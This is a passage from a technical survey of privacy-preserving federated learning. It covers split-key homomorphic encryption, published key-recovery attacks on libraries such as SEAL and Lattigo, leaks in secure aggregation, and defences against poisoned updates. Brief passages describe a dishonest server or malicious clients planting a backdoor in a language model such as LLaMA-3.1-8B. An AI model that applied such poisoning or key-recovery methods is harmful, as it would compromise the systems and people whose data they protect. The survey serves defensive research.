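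Some later systems kept the 2019 design. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, list a federated learning system from 2024 that has the same leak. Their scheme, SMHE, keeps the separate keys, but each client also encrypts a random mask and sends it with its update. The server uses the encrypted masks and public keys to mix each client's ciphertext with those of two neighbours. A client's partial decryption then no longer matches its own ciphertext, but the masks cancel in the total.

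Wu and colleagues tested SMHE with 50 clients and removed up to half of them. Accuracy stayed above 85% on handwritten digits and 66% on a set of object photographs. With threshold HE that required 80% of the clients, training failed once more than a fifth were missing, but a 50% threshold would have let training continue. SMHE needs a partial decryption from every client whose update is in the total. It can therefore handle clients that drop out before the server adds the updates, but a client that uploads its update and then disappears still blocks that total.

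| | Threshold HE, all n clients | Threshold HE, any t clients | Multi-key HE (SMHE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Clients build a common public key | Clients also exchange pieces of their key shares | Each client creates its keys alone |
| Needed to decrypt | All n clients | Any t clients | Every client in the total |
| Clients who can expose another's update with the server's help | n − 1 | t | All the others in the total |
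| New client | Needs a new common key to hold a share | Can get a share from t clients | Brings its own key |
| Size of the encrypted total | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with the number of clients |

### Giving the shares to servers

Phones are poorly suited to holding key shares because they often go offline. In Mario, a group of servers holds the shares instead. The servers create the key together once. Each client then encrypts its update under the public key and sends it to a leading server. All the servers receive the ciphertexts, and t of them decrypt the total. Clients can drop out freely because they don't help to decrypt.

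If t servers collude, they can read everything, as they can when clients split their updates among several servers. But a client uploads only one ciphertext and some short extra data, instead of a separate share for every server. Nguyen and colleagues report that Mario is 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, a system with two servers, and 283 times as fast as Prio+.

Most threshold systems protect only against semi-honest parties, but in designing Mario, Nguyen and colleagues also considered servers that break the rules. A server might hand out wrong key pieces during set-up, return a false partial decryption, or send clients an altered model. Mario's servers check one another's key pieces, and its clients compare the model they receive with short fingerprints of it from the other servers. Updates stay private as long as fewer than t servers are malicious, and a correct result also requires that fewer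 than half are.

### What splitting the key costs

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed an aggregation of 1,638,400 parameters on one thread of a laptop processor, without network delays.

| | 16 clients, BFV or CKKS | 32 clients, BFV | 32 clients, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the keys | 0.0044 s | 0.0103 s | 0.0101 s |
| Encryption | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Addition by the server | 0.24 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
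| Collective decryption | 2.5 s | 5.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 8.7 s | 8.0 s |

The doubling comes mainly from changes to the encryption, not from the extra clients. For the larger group, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also raised the precision from 45 to 60 bits, and the software had to process each ciphertext coefficient in nine or ten parts instead of four. This slows encryption and decryption for every client, whatever the size of the group.

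Sending the data could take longer than computing it. With the settings for 16 clients, each client's ciphertexts would take up about 98 megabytes, compared with 6.6 megabytes for the same parameters as ordinary 4-byte numbers. Its partial decryptions would add 49 megabytes, which a client with a shared key would not have to send.

None of these studies compares a split-key scheme with a shared-key version of the same scheme on the same machine, which would show exactly what splitting the key adds. Ma and colleagues came closest by comparing xMK-CKKS with shared-key Paillier on ten Jetson Nano computers, using a 492-parameter model that detects falls among elderly people. Each client's ciphertext took 87 kilobytes with xMK-CKKS and 296 kilobytes with Paillier. Collective decryption added 43 kilobytes in each direction, so xMK-CKKS still needed less traffic. The Paillier figure is about 600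 bytes per parameter, which suggests that the clients encrypted each number separately and that the test mostly shows the advantage of packing.

With encryption, accuracy was 93.4% after training with 20 passes through the local data per round, compared with 93.8% without encryption. The computers drew 2.4 watts with xMK-CKKS and 2.1 watts with Paillier. Ma and colleagues call these figures energy consumption, but watts measure power. Paillier took much longer, so it could have used more energy overall.

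Largillier and colleagues compared threshold CKKS with unencrypted training for four clients, three of whom had to help decrypt. Encryption lengthened a round from 10.6 to 17.3 seconds for a small image model, and from 159 to 167 seconds for a model that classifies breast cancers from gene activity, where training and waiting already took much longer. For the image model, encryption, addition and decryption took 2.8 of the 6.7 extra seconds, and network traffic and waiting took most of the rest. With 16 clients and a threshold of nine, communication alone took 14.2 seconds, compared with under 0.1 seconds without encryption. All the clients ran on one machine, so hospitals in different cities would probably wait longer.

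Hosseini and colleagues trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on eight machines, any four of which could decrypt. Each training step took 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 without encryption. Having clients compress their gradients 75-fold before encrypting them reduced the time to 2.9 seconds but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. Further compression would not help, because the compressed gradient already fits in a single ciphertext. These timings are not comparable with those of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, who used a ciphertext modulus of at least 240 bits rather than 60, leaving much more room for smudging noise.

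Wu and colleagues measured how much traffic separate client keys add. For an image network with 1.25 million parameters, SMHE needed 139.5 megabytes per round and threshold HE needed 76.5 megabytes. For a network with about 109,000 parameters, SMHE needed 16 megabytes and threshold HE needed 7 megabytes, which is more than the twofold increase that the paper gives as the limit.

SMHE created keys much faster, taking 0.08 seconds per client compared with 5.09 for threshold HE. Wu and colleagues estimate that training the smaller network takes 6.2 hours with SMHE and 7.75 with threshold HE, but they seem to have counted key creation in every round. The reported traffic for threshold HE corresponds to about 3,100 rounds, so creating keys in each one would take 4.4 hours. If the clients created their keys only once, threshold HE would take a little over three hours, about half as long as SMHE.

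*An Ultra-Robust Privacy Preserving Scheme for Federated Learning using Distributed Homomorphic Encryption* (Mastour, Sliman and colleagues, 2026) combines threshold sharing with a procedure for handling clients that drop out. The scheme's accuracy was within 1% of unencrypted federated averaging and about 15% better than xMK-CKKS. Encryption alone is unlikely to explain the gap with xMK-CKKS, since Ma and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with that system. It may come from how the two systems handle missing clients or from the settings used.

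### What can still fail

Even when the key is split, training still depends on a single server and stops if that server crashes. In the systems by Ma and Hosseini and their colleagues, the server also collects the partial decryptions and reads the total, so these systems lose one of the main advantages of homomorphic encryption over masking, which is hiding the total from the server. Largillier and colleagues keep the total from the server by having the clients exchange partial decryptions directly.

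A dishonest server could send the clients one client's ciphertext in place of the total, and they would unknowingly decrypt that client's update for the server. The basic protocol assumes a semi-honest server, so it does nothing to prevent this. Mario's servers check that a ciphertext is the sum of the clients' ciphertexts before decrypting it.

Security also depends on the few messages exchanged during set-up. In the simple threshold protocol, all clients have to be online for this step. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also require authenticated channels, which let the parties confirm who sent each message. Without them, a server that passes on the pieces of the public key could substitute its own key and read everything the clients encrypt with it. Hosseini and colleagues also let the server choose the common random value p₁, and a dishonest server could choose one that weakens the keys.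 Largillier and colleagues assume that the clients agree on this value among themselves and do not collude, although protection against collusion is a main reason for splitting a key.

The remaining weak point is the software, because one flaw in a program that clients share could expose all of them at once. Morona-Mínguez et al., Hosseini et al. and Largillier et al. all built on the same open-source encryption library, Lattigo. Anyone who can update every client's software could also collect all the key shares, whatever the threshold.

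## How decrypted results can leak the key

Splitting the key stops any one client from decrypting alone, but the clients still decrypt a total together in every round, and the result can reveal the key. In BFV and CKKS, a decrypted total can contain traces of the small random errors that hide each message, and anyone who learns enough about those errors can work out the key.

In the earlier toy example, the encrypted total was the pair (701, 4). The key holder computed 701 + 4·s modulo 1000, where s is the secret key, and got 697. An observer who has the pair and the number 697 can solve that equation for s. The key must be −1, 0 or 1, and only −1 fits. A real key has thousands of coefficients, so the observer needs thousands of equations, but every decrypted result provides more of them.

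CKKS decryption returns a number like 697, but BFV rounds it to 7, so the observer learns only that 701 + 4·s lies between 650 and 750, which is true for all three possible keys.

### Two definitions of security

The usual standard for encryption is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). It is defined by a game in which an attacker, who can encrypt anything with the public key, receives an encryption of either 0 or 1 and guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability of a correct guess, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. A scheme meets this standard if no practical attacker has an advantage noticeably above 0. The attacker never sees a decrypted result, so the definition does not cover what those results leak.

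In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, which also lets the attacker see some decrypted results. The attacker submits pairs of messages and receives encryptions of either all the first messages or all the second ones. It can then ask for computations on the ciphertexts, and for the decryption of any result that would be the same in both cases. Suppose it submits the pairs (3, 5) and (4, 2). The sum is 7 either way, so the attacker may see it decrypted. Since the attacker already knows the sum, this should not help it tell which messages were encrypted.

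This matches secure aggregation, where everyone may know the total but not the individual updates. The definition covers only honestly generated ciphertexts. If attackers could have any ciphertext decrypted, all these schemes would fail.

### From approximate schemes to exact ones

Li and Micciancio showed that CKKS does not meet their security definition. An attacker who has ciphertexts and their decrypted results can recover the whole secret key, even if the attacker made the ciphertexts itself. The attack worked on most of the main software libraries that offered CKKS. Li and Micciancio also concluded that exact schemes such as BFV were immune.

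Two papers corrected this in 2024. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues point out that the proof of immunity assumes decryption almost never gives a wrong answer. (FHE, or fully homomorphic encryption, supports any computation on encrypted data.) Most fast implementations only estimate how the noise will grow and accept a small but real chance of error. When an attacker already knows the correct answer and decryption gives a different one, the attacker learns that the noise has crossed the rounding limit, which is a clue to its size.

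Cheon and colleagues show that decrypted results add at most the error probability times the number of decryptions to the attacker's advantage in the guessing game, and they give an attack that comes close to this limit. With an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, a million decryptions add about one in a million. With 2⁻¹⁷, the rate in one software tool for the TFHE scheme, 13,000 decryptions add about 10%.

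Both groups recovered the key, which is harder than winning the guessing game. *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, by Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, describes attacks on several libraries with parameters meant to be secure. The security levels below estimate how hard it is for an attacker who never sees a decrypted result to find the key.

| Library and scheme | Security level | Ciphertexts needed | Decryptions needed | Time |
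|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 227 bits | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 bits | 32,700 | 6.6 million | 75 min 30 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 217 bits | 7,983 | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 bits | 5,608 | 223,098 | 0.4 s |

Only one library, HElib, resisted. It keeps an estimate of the noise and refuses to decrypt when the estimate is too high.

How practical an attack is depends on the settings. Cheon and colleagues broke the default BFV settings of OpenFHE. In another library, TFHE-rs, waiting for a single error would have taken about 300 years on one processor thread, so they simulated the errors and found the whole key from 256 of them.

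Decrypted results pose a greater risk when the key is split among clients. If clients all share one key, they gain nothing from a leak because they already have it. Clients who hold only a share see ciphertexts and results but must not learn the key, so Checri and colleagues treat each one as a potential attacker. They tested an attack with five parties and the small default smudging noise in version 5 of Lattigo, the library behind several of the split-key systems described earlier. It recovered the key in 18 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes when a single party held the key. Noise with a standard deviation of 2³⁰, about a billion, would not have stopped the attack, but the attacker would have needed about 50 times as many ciphertexts.

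### Attacks during federated training

The attackers in these tests chose which sums to decrypt, often hundreds of thousands of times. A server that averages updates performs one fixed calculation per round, so the risk may be lower there than in the tests. In 2024, Alexandru and colleagues proposed a narrower definition of security that covers only the calculation the parties have agreed on. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt it for federated learning and assume that the server and clients follow their instructions.

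*Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning* (Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues, 2025) adapted key-recovery attacks from 2024 to federated training. Either the server or a single client could recover the key, with very little effect on the progress of training or the quality of the final model. Because there was some effect, the attacker probably departs slightly from the protocol, which is not covered by a security definition that assumes everyone follows it. Clients who check only the model's accuracy would be unlikely to notice.

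The server may also get decrypted results without attacking anything, as in Checri and colleagues' example of a model that its owners later publish. In a shared-key CKKS system, the server already has the ciphertexts of the final average, and publishing the model at full precision would give it the matching decrypted result. If the server recovered the key, it could read every update it had kept from that training.

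### When the decrypting group changes

Threshold schemes that need only t of the n clients to decrypt often fix the decrypting group in advance, and the group can change from round to round. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) was the first paper to properly define security for this arrangement.

There are two security definitions. The weaker one allows a group other than the chosen one to decrypt, provided it has at least t members. Under the stronger one, any group other than the chosen one must learn nothing. The main existing schemes, which Mouchet and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024, fail even the weaker definition.

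The attack combines partial decryptions from different groups. In the earlier example, client A multiplies its share by 2 when it decrypts with B and by 3/2 when it decrypts with C. An attacker who sees the same secret share multiplied by different known factors may be able to cancel the noise.

Colin de Verdière and colleagues fix this by having each client mask its partial decryption with pseudorandom numbers. Their construction is simple and meets the stronger definition.

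### Leaks in multi-key schemes

In the 2019 multi-key schemes described earlier, partial decryptions expose the updates but not the keys. Wu and colleagues found the same leak in a 2023 improvement of those schemes and in a system for sparse Gaussian processes, a statistical method. If the clients broadcast their messages, every other client can also read the updates without breaking the protocol.

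More smudging noise would not help, because noise small enough for the parties to read the total also leaves each update readable. The cancelling masks that Wu and colleagues added close the leak, and with CKKS the running time and traffic were less than twice those of the older scheme.

### Hiding the errors under more noise

The standard defence against key leakage is to make the smudging noise far larger than the errors it hides. Suppose the error in a decrypted total is either −3 or 3, and the clients add a random whole number between −1,000 and 1,000. If the error and the random number sum to 412, both errors are equally likely. Only a sum close to either end of the range reveals the error, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

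To stop their attack, Checri and colleagues recommend noise whose variance is 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, where λ is the security level in bits. At λ = 128, the recommended noise has a standard deviation 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) times that of the ciphertext noise.

The ciphertext modulus must be large enough to hold the smudging noise. With 32 clients, polynomials with 8,192 coefficients and results accurate to 20 bits, the formulas from Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give a modulus of about 50 bits without the noise and 119 bits with it, which makes each ciphertext 2.4 times as large. The random numbers used for the noise are also too large for a processor to handle in one step, which slows decryption.

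Okada and Takagi (2026), in *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server*, call the large modulus of earlier threshold schemes a major drawback because it lengthens the ciphertexts, keys and partial decryptions. A 2024 scheme reduces the problem by having a partly trusted server shorten the ciphertexts before decryption. Okada and Takagi aim to keep the partial decryptions short without that server.

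### Preventing errors and replacing keys

When one party holds a BFV key, the software can make wrong answers practically impossible by using a larger modulus, tracking the noise and blocking decryption when the noise exceeds a set limit, as HElib does. Checri and colleagues calculated that, for four multiplications in a row, the modulus grew from 240 to 289 bits and each multiplication took about 35% longer. Across calculations with one to ten multiplications in a row, the slowdown ranged from none to almost fourfold. Averaging needs few multiplications or none, so its slowdown should be near the low end of that range.

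Rounding does not help CKKS, which always leaves errors in the result. Nor is it enough for threshold BFV, because the rounding happens only after the clients combine their partial decryptions, so anyone who sees the partial decryptions can see the total before rounding.

In MOSAIC-FL, the decrypting clients can be a fixed group or the first t to report that they are ready. Largillier and colleagues renew the keys in every round, so partial decryptions from different rounds no longer involve the same shares. They describe the extra time this takes as negligible compared with training and communication.

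New keys do not protect the round in which the clients use them. Encrypting the updates to a large model takes hundreds or thousands of ciphertexts, all under the same key, and an attacker who recovered that key could read that round's updates. Largillier and colleagues therefore also add smudging noise.

### Cancelling the noise

A client that encrypts with a public key cannot remove the resulting noise, because part of it comes from errors in the key that no single client knows. A client that encrypts with its own secret key knows all the noise it adds. In September 2026 Morona-Mínguez and colleagues published a protocol that uses this to remove the noise instead of hiding it:

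1. **Set-up.** Each client i creates its own secret key sᵢ. The clients also give one another random masks rᵢ that add up to zero.
2. **Encryption.** The clients agree on a random polynomial a. Client i sends the server bᵢ = −a·(sᵢ + rᵢ) + eᵢ + Δ·mᵢ, where mᵢ is its update, and remembers the error eᵢ.
3. **Addition.** The server adds up the ciphertexts.
4. **Decryption.** Client i sends hᵢ = a·sᵢ − eᵢ + e′ᵢ, where e′ᵢ is a small new error. Adding all the h values to the encrypted total cancels the keys, masks and old errors, and leaves Δ times the total update plus the new errors.

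Here is the protocol with single numbers, with a modulus of 1000, Δ = 100 and a = 57.

| | Key | Mask | Update | Old error | Ciphertext | New error | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 123 | 300 | 1 | 2 | 991 | 1 | 10 |
| Client B | 456 | 250 | 2 | −1 | 957 | −2 | 991 |
| Client C | 789 | 450 | 4 | 3 | 780 | 2 | 972 |
| Sum modulo 1000 | 368 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 728 | 1 | 973 |

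The sum 728 + 973 is 701 modulo 1000, which rounds to a total of 7. The remaining error of 1 comes only from the new errors, so it reveals nothing about the old ones. The masks prevent the leak that occurs in older multi-key schemes. If the server adds A's partial decryption to A's ciphertext, it gets 10 + 991 = 1 modulo 1000 instead of something near 100.

The new errors can be as small as the old ones, so the modulus no longer has to be larger to fit smudging noise. Every client uses the same a, so each sends only one polynomial per ciphertext instead of two. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues compared the protocol with threshold HE for 32 clients and 16.4 million parameters, on one processor thread and without network delays. Times are in seconds, and the encryption and decryption times are for one client.

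| | New protocol, BFV | New protocol, CKKS | Threshold BFV | Threshold CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 21 bits | 30 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Set-up, once | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Encryption | 2.56 | 2.53 | 6.45 | 12.61 |
| Addition by the server | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.44 | 3.13 |
| Collective decryption | 2.13 | 2.34 | 28.76 | 37.29 |
| Total without set-up | 6.12 | 6.35 | 37.65 | 53.03 |

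The new protocol was six times as fast with BFV and eight times as fast with CKKS, mostly because the clients no longer generate the large noise. Set-up took longer but stayed under a second even with 512 clients.

With the settings in the table, a client's encrypted update would take about 86 megabytes instead of 490, a 5.7-fold saving. The same parameters take 66 megabytes unencrypted, as 4-byte numbers. The paper's general estimate for 20-bit precision is an eightfold saving, but it leaves out a term that enlarges the BFV modulus at this precision. The estimated saving is 13 to 16 times at 5 bits and about 3.3 times at 128 bits.

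The security proof covers a semi-honest server that colludes with all but one of the clients, but not parties that deviate from the protocol. In basic threshold schemes, a dishonest server can trick the clients into decrypting one client's ciphertext instead of the total. That attack would not work here as long as the server has no influence on a, because the partial decryptions do not depend on anything the server sends.

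The protocol also requires a private, authenticated channel between each pair of clients during set-up. The clients must never use the same a twice with the same keys, and they have to store their errors until the round ends. They can compute only sums and averages, so they cannot use rules that resist manipulated updates, such as taking the median. Every client in the set-up has to finish the round, because the masks cancel only if all of them are present. If clients come and go, each round would need a new set-up, which seems practical given the timings.

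### CKKS or BFV for averaging

Researchers disagree about which scheme suits averaging better once clients add smudging noise. Checri and colleagues argue that the noise makes CKKS unattractive for split keys because CKKS leaves it in the result, where it could make 64-bit data unusable, while BFV rounds it away.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues reply that the clients can raise the scaling factor Δ until the noise is small compared with the update. This requires a larger modulus, but BFV needs one as well, to keep the noise below the rounding limit. Their formulas for the smallest modulus q are:

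- BFV: q > 2tB + t²
- CKKS: q > 2B(1/ε + 1)

B is the largest possible noise, t is the number of different values BFV can represent, and ε is the largest error allowed in CKKS for totals between −1 and 1. If t equals 1/ε, the moduli the two schemes need differ mainly by a t² term. In the threshold example with 32 clients, B is about 2⁹⁷, so this term matters only above about 98 bits of precision, far more than averaging needs. Both schemes therefore need about the same modulus, so the noise is not a reason to prefer BFV over CKKS.

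In the noise-cancelling protocol, B is only about 600, so t² starts to matter once t reaches about 10 bits. At 20 bits, BFV needs a 41-bit modulus and CKKS a 31-bit one. In their 2024 comparison, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that t² comes from one particular way of rounding in BFV. If the clients divide by Δ instead, the advantage of CKKS largely disappears.

With a split key, BFV took 38 seconds and CKKS took 53. In the new protocol, the two took almost the same time at ordinary precision, but CKKS slowed to 17 seconds at 80 bits because the software had to work with numbers longer than a processor handles in one step. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues attribute this gap to the implementation. They recommend BFV for exact or low-precision averages and CKKS as the required precision grows.

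They also suggest that the noise CKKS leaves in the average could help hide the training data. At 20 bits of precision, that noise is at most about a millionth of the largest possible value. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues calculated that noise of about that size gives almost no guarantee against gradient inversion, so CKKS would need much more noise to protect the average itself.

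## What the protection does not cover

Even if no attacker obtains a key, the clients receive the combined result after every round, and with masking the server sees it too. That result can reveal training data. Hiding individual updates also makes dishonest clients harder to catch.

### What a single total reveals

Each client can subtract its own contribution from the total, as the two hospitals could in the earlier example. With more than two clients, this lets it work out the average of the others' updates.

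*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* measured how much training text a client can recover from the average of the clients' updates. The attacking client needed only the model before and after the round, the learning rate and its own gradient. Four other clients had each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, and every sentence it reported was in the training data.

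Larger groups of clients gave only partial protection. When 64 clients had eight sentences of eight tokens each, the attacker recovered 43% of the 512 sentences. When four clients had 128 sentences each, it recovered 41%, so the number of sentences in the average seems to matter more than the number of clients. Recovery falls towards zero as the number of tokens in the average grows much larger. The full attack also works only on language models with one layer design, and a reduced version is less precise on others.

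### Totals that overlap

Totals from different rounds can reveal more together than separately. Mansouri and colleagues describe an attack late in training, when updates change little from one round to the next. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 12, 30 and 7, which add up to 49. If A misses the next round and the total falls to 37, anyone who sees both totals can estimate that A's update was 12.

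An attacker can estimate one client's update by combining sums from different groups of clients, even if no round includes everyone. Suppose updates stayed the same between rounds. If those from A and B added up to 42, A and C to 19, and B and C to 37, then A's update would be (42 + 19 − 37) / 2 = 12. Real updates vary between rounds, so this method gives only an estimate of each client's average update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an earlier attack in which a server that only observed used such estimates to infer whether a particular record was in a client's data. The paper's own attack estimates selected features of the updates instead, which made these inferences more accurate.

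Security proofs can miss leakage across rounds. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that its protocol stays secure over many rounds because clients use fresh randomness in each one. That protects the shares, but anyone who knows who took part in each round can still combine the totals to try to separate individual clients' updates. Selecting clients in fixed batches would help. If clients A and B always take part together, no combination of totals can separate their updates, although a dropout would break up the batch.

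Clients' updates can also leak when there is no central server. In decentralised federated learning, each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, so clients see different but overlapping totals. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that colluding clients who follow the protocol can use these totals to recover honest clients' updates, even without knowing the weights in the averages. The attack depends on sparse networks, in which each client has few neighbours. It worked on images, tables and text, and the attackers could then reconstruct training data from the recovered updates.

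### A server that breaks the rules

The attackers described so far follow the protocol, but a malicious server may not. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that such a server can learn about one client's data however many clients take part, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. The server sends clients different versions of the model, chosen so that every update except the target's is zero, which makes the total equal to the target's update.

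According to *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), systems based on MPC and homomorphic encryption have the same weakness. However, if only the clients can decrypt the total, the server also needs help from one of them.

Clients can defend themselves by checking that they all received the same model. They can compare short fingerprints of it, as in Mario, or generate their masks partly from the fingerprint, so that the masks cancel only if the models match. Neither check helps if the server sends everyone the same doctored model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each client run statistical tests on the model's parameters before training, and concludes that with such tests these attacks pose no serious threat to practical systems. The tests target known attacks, so a new one might get past them.

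A minimum group size also helps, but clients whose updates are zero still count towards it. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore applies the minimum to each entry of the update, so the server learns an entry's total only if at least t clients sent a non-zero value for it. A server that controls enough clients could still reach t with values it already knows, so t has to be larger than the number of clients an attacker could control.

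Using several servers removes the single party that sees every total. In TAPFed, which Xu and colleagues built, no server can read the total on its own, so a curious server cannot compare totals across rounds, but the clients still can.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out that ordinary secure aggregation also does not stop a dishonest server from altering the final model, for example by adding a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the paper's tests, which used Meta's language model LLaMA-3.1-8B with mental health and medical questions, a server that saw only summed gradients could still extract information about the clients' data.

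Verifiable aggregation lets clients check that the servers added the updates correctly, but it does not show whether the clients sent honest updates. In the 2026 two-server protocol, a server that reports a false total must also forge a matching check value. If it has to guess among R possible values, it succeeds with a probability of at most 1/R, provided the two servers do not collude.

### Poisoned updates

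Suppose five clients send the updates 10, 12, 13, 17 and 90, and the last client is malicious. The average is 28.4, compared with 13 for the honest clients alone. A server that could read the updates would detect the 90, but secure aggregation hides it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that one such client can stop a model trained by plain averaging from converging. A more careful attacker could use its update to add a backdoor while leaving the model's overall accuracy almost unchanged.

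One response is to limit how much a client can contribute. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. If no entry may exceed 20, the malicious client can raise the average only to 14.4. Systems such as RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and ELSA enforce such limits with proofs or similar checks. A harmful update within the limit still gets through, though, and many malicious clients can each push the average a little. In some other systems, each client sends only the sign of each entry, so no client has more than one vote. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* notes that this slows training.

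Another response is to replace the average with a rule that resists extreme values:

- **Trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values of each entry and averages the rest. Dropping 10 and 90 in the example gives 14.
- **Krum** picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours.
- **FLTrust** gives each update a weight based on how closely its direction matches an update the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

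To use Krum, the server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, then selects the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, it sums the squared distances to the two nearest.

| Client | Update | Krum score | Score multiplied by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 117 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 45 |
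| C | 13 | 10 | 90 |
| D | 17 | 41 | 369 |
| E (malicious) | 90 | 11,258 | 101,322 |

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum, which selects a single client's update, have to compare and sort updates, while most secure aggregation protocols can only add them. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether the two are compatible.

### PRoVeFL: robust rules on encrypted updates

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, get around this by decrypting the comparisons but not the updates. Two or more servers work together:

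1. **Set-up.** The servers create a threshold key, and all of them have to help decrypt. They also create a random number r that none of them knows, and publish an encryption of it.
2. **Encryption.** Each client cuts its update into one piece per server. It multiplies the encrypted r by each entry, which gives an encryption of r times the entry, and sends each server its piece. For each entry u it also publishes a commitment, gᵘ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic takes place in a large mathematical group.
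3. **Comparison.** The servers compute what the rule needs under encryption. For Krum, this is the squared difference between every pair of clients. They then decrypt the results together.
4. **Checking.** The other servers use the commitments to check each server's results and stop the protocol if any of them is wrong.
5. **Selection.** The servers apply the rule to the decrypted results without further encryption, which is fast.

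Multiplying every update by r multiplies every Krum score by r², so the order of the scores stays the same. If r were 3, the servers would see the last column of the table above and choose B without learning the real scores. Kasyap and colleagues say that the updates stay private as long as one server is honest. However, any server that goes offline blocks decryption.

The test compared PRoVeFL with two earlier systems that use several servers. It used a simple limit on the size of each entry because ELSA does not support more complex rules. The table shows the results for 200 clients, 500,000 parameters and two PRoVeFL servers.

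| System | Time per client | Sent per client | Time per server | Sent per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 78.3 s | 262 MB | 458 s | 0.01 MB |
| ELSA | 38.0 s | 258 MB | 31.4 s | 12.8 GB |
| PRoVeFL | 0.73 s | 20 MB | 3.5 s | 10 MB |

Robust aggregation rules need far more traffic than a limit on the overall size of each update. With two servers, 100 clients and a model of only 100,000 parameters, the limit needed 0.005 gigabytes, FLTrust 0.26, trimmed mean 2.3 and Krum 13. Kasyap and colleagues report 26 gigabytes for Krum with 200 clients, but the true figure may be nearer 50, because Krum compares every pair of clients and doubling their number should roughly quadruple the traffic.

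The rules were tested against two kinds of poisoning, using an image model that reached about 90% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell only slightly when 40% of the clients were malicious.

PRoVeFL's privacy seems weaker than its proofs imply. Krum uses one client's update as the result, so everyone who receives the new model sees that client's update in full. In the example, all the clients would learn B's update, 12. Encryption can't prevent this, because the update is the intended output.

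The servers also see the differences between clients' updates, each multiplied by the same r. The proof shows that each of these numbers looks random on its own, but a server can compare them and learn that one difference is, for example, four times another. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each number so that a server and a client cannot work out r together. These amounts must be too small to change the order of the numbers, so they would leave the ratios between large differences almost unchanged.

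The commitments can also reveal the entries of an update. Clients add no randomness, so the same entry u always gives the same commitment gᵘ, and anyone who sees it can compute gᵘ for guessed values of u until one matches. An entry stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, few enough to try them all. The security proof assumes that u is hard to find from gᵘ, which is true only if u could be any of an enormous range of numbers.

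### When checking updates reveals them

In other systems, the check for poisoned updates has exposed the updates completely. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in ShieldFL, where two servers each hold part of a Paillier key. To detect poisoning, the servers measure how similar each client's gradient is to a common reference gradient. Server 1 masks both gradients with random noise, and server 2 decrypts the noisy versions and compares them.

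The flaw is that server 1 adds the same noise to a client's entry and the reference entry, so server 2 can cancel the noise by subtracting one from the other. Suppose a client's entry is 12, the reference entry is 5 and the noise is 40. Server 2 receives 52 and 45, and can calculate that the client's entry is 7 above the reference. If another client's entry is 30 and the noise is 61, server 2 receives 91 and 66, which differ by 25. It can then calculate that the two clients' entries differ by 18.

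Server 2 learns these differences for every client and every entry, so if it finds any one gradient, it can work out all the others. Wu, Luo and colleagues argue that it can find one because ShieldFL scales every gradient to length 1, which limits the possible values. Server 2 does not have to break the protocol or collude with anyone. Two similar systems, PEFL and LSFL, also leaked private data while comparing gradients. Wu, Luo and colleagues propose a replacement that uses fully homomorphic encryption for the comparison.

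Secret sharing can stop a single server from inferring information about a client's data from its updates, but it doesn't protect against someone who has both servers' shares. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions at oilfield sites, clients split their updates between two servers, which filter out suspicious updates without reconstructing them. An attacker that could read the plain updates estimated the mix of attack types at each site with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means a perfect ranking. With only one server's shares, the correlation was 0.00. With both servers' shares, the attacker did as well as with the plain updates.

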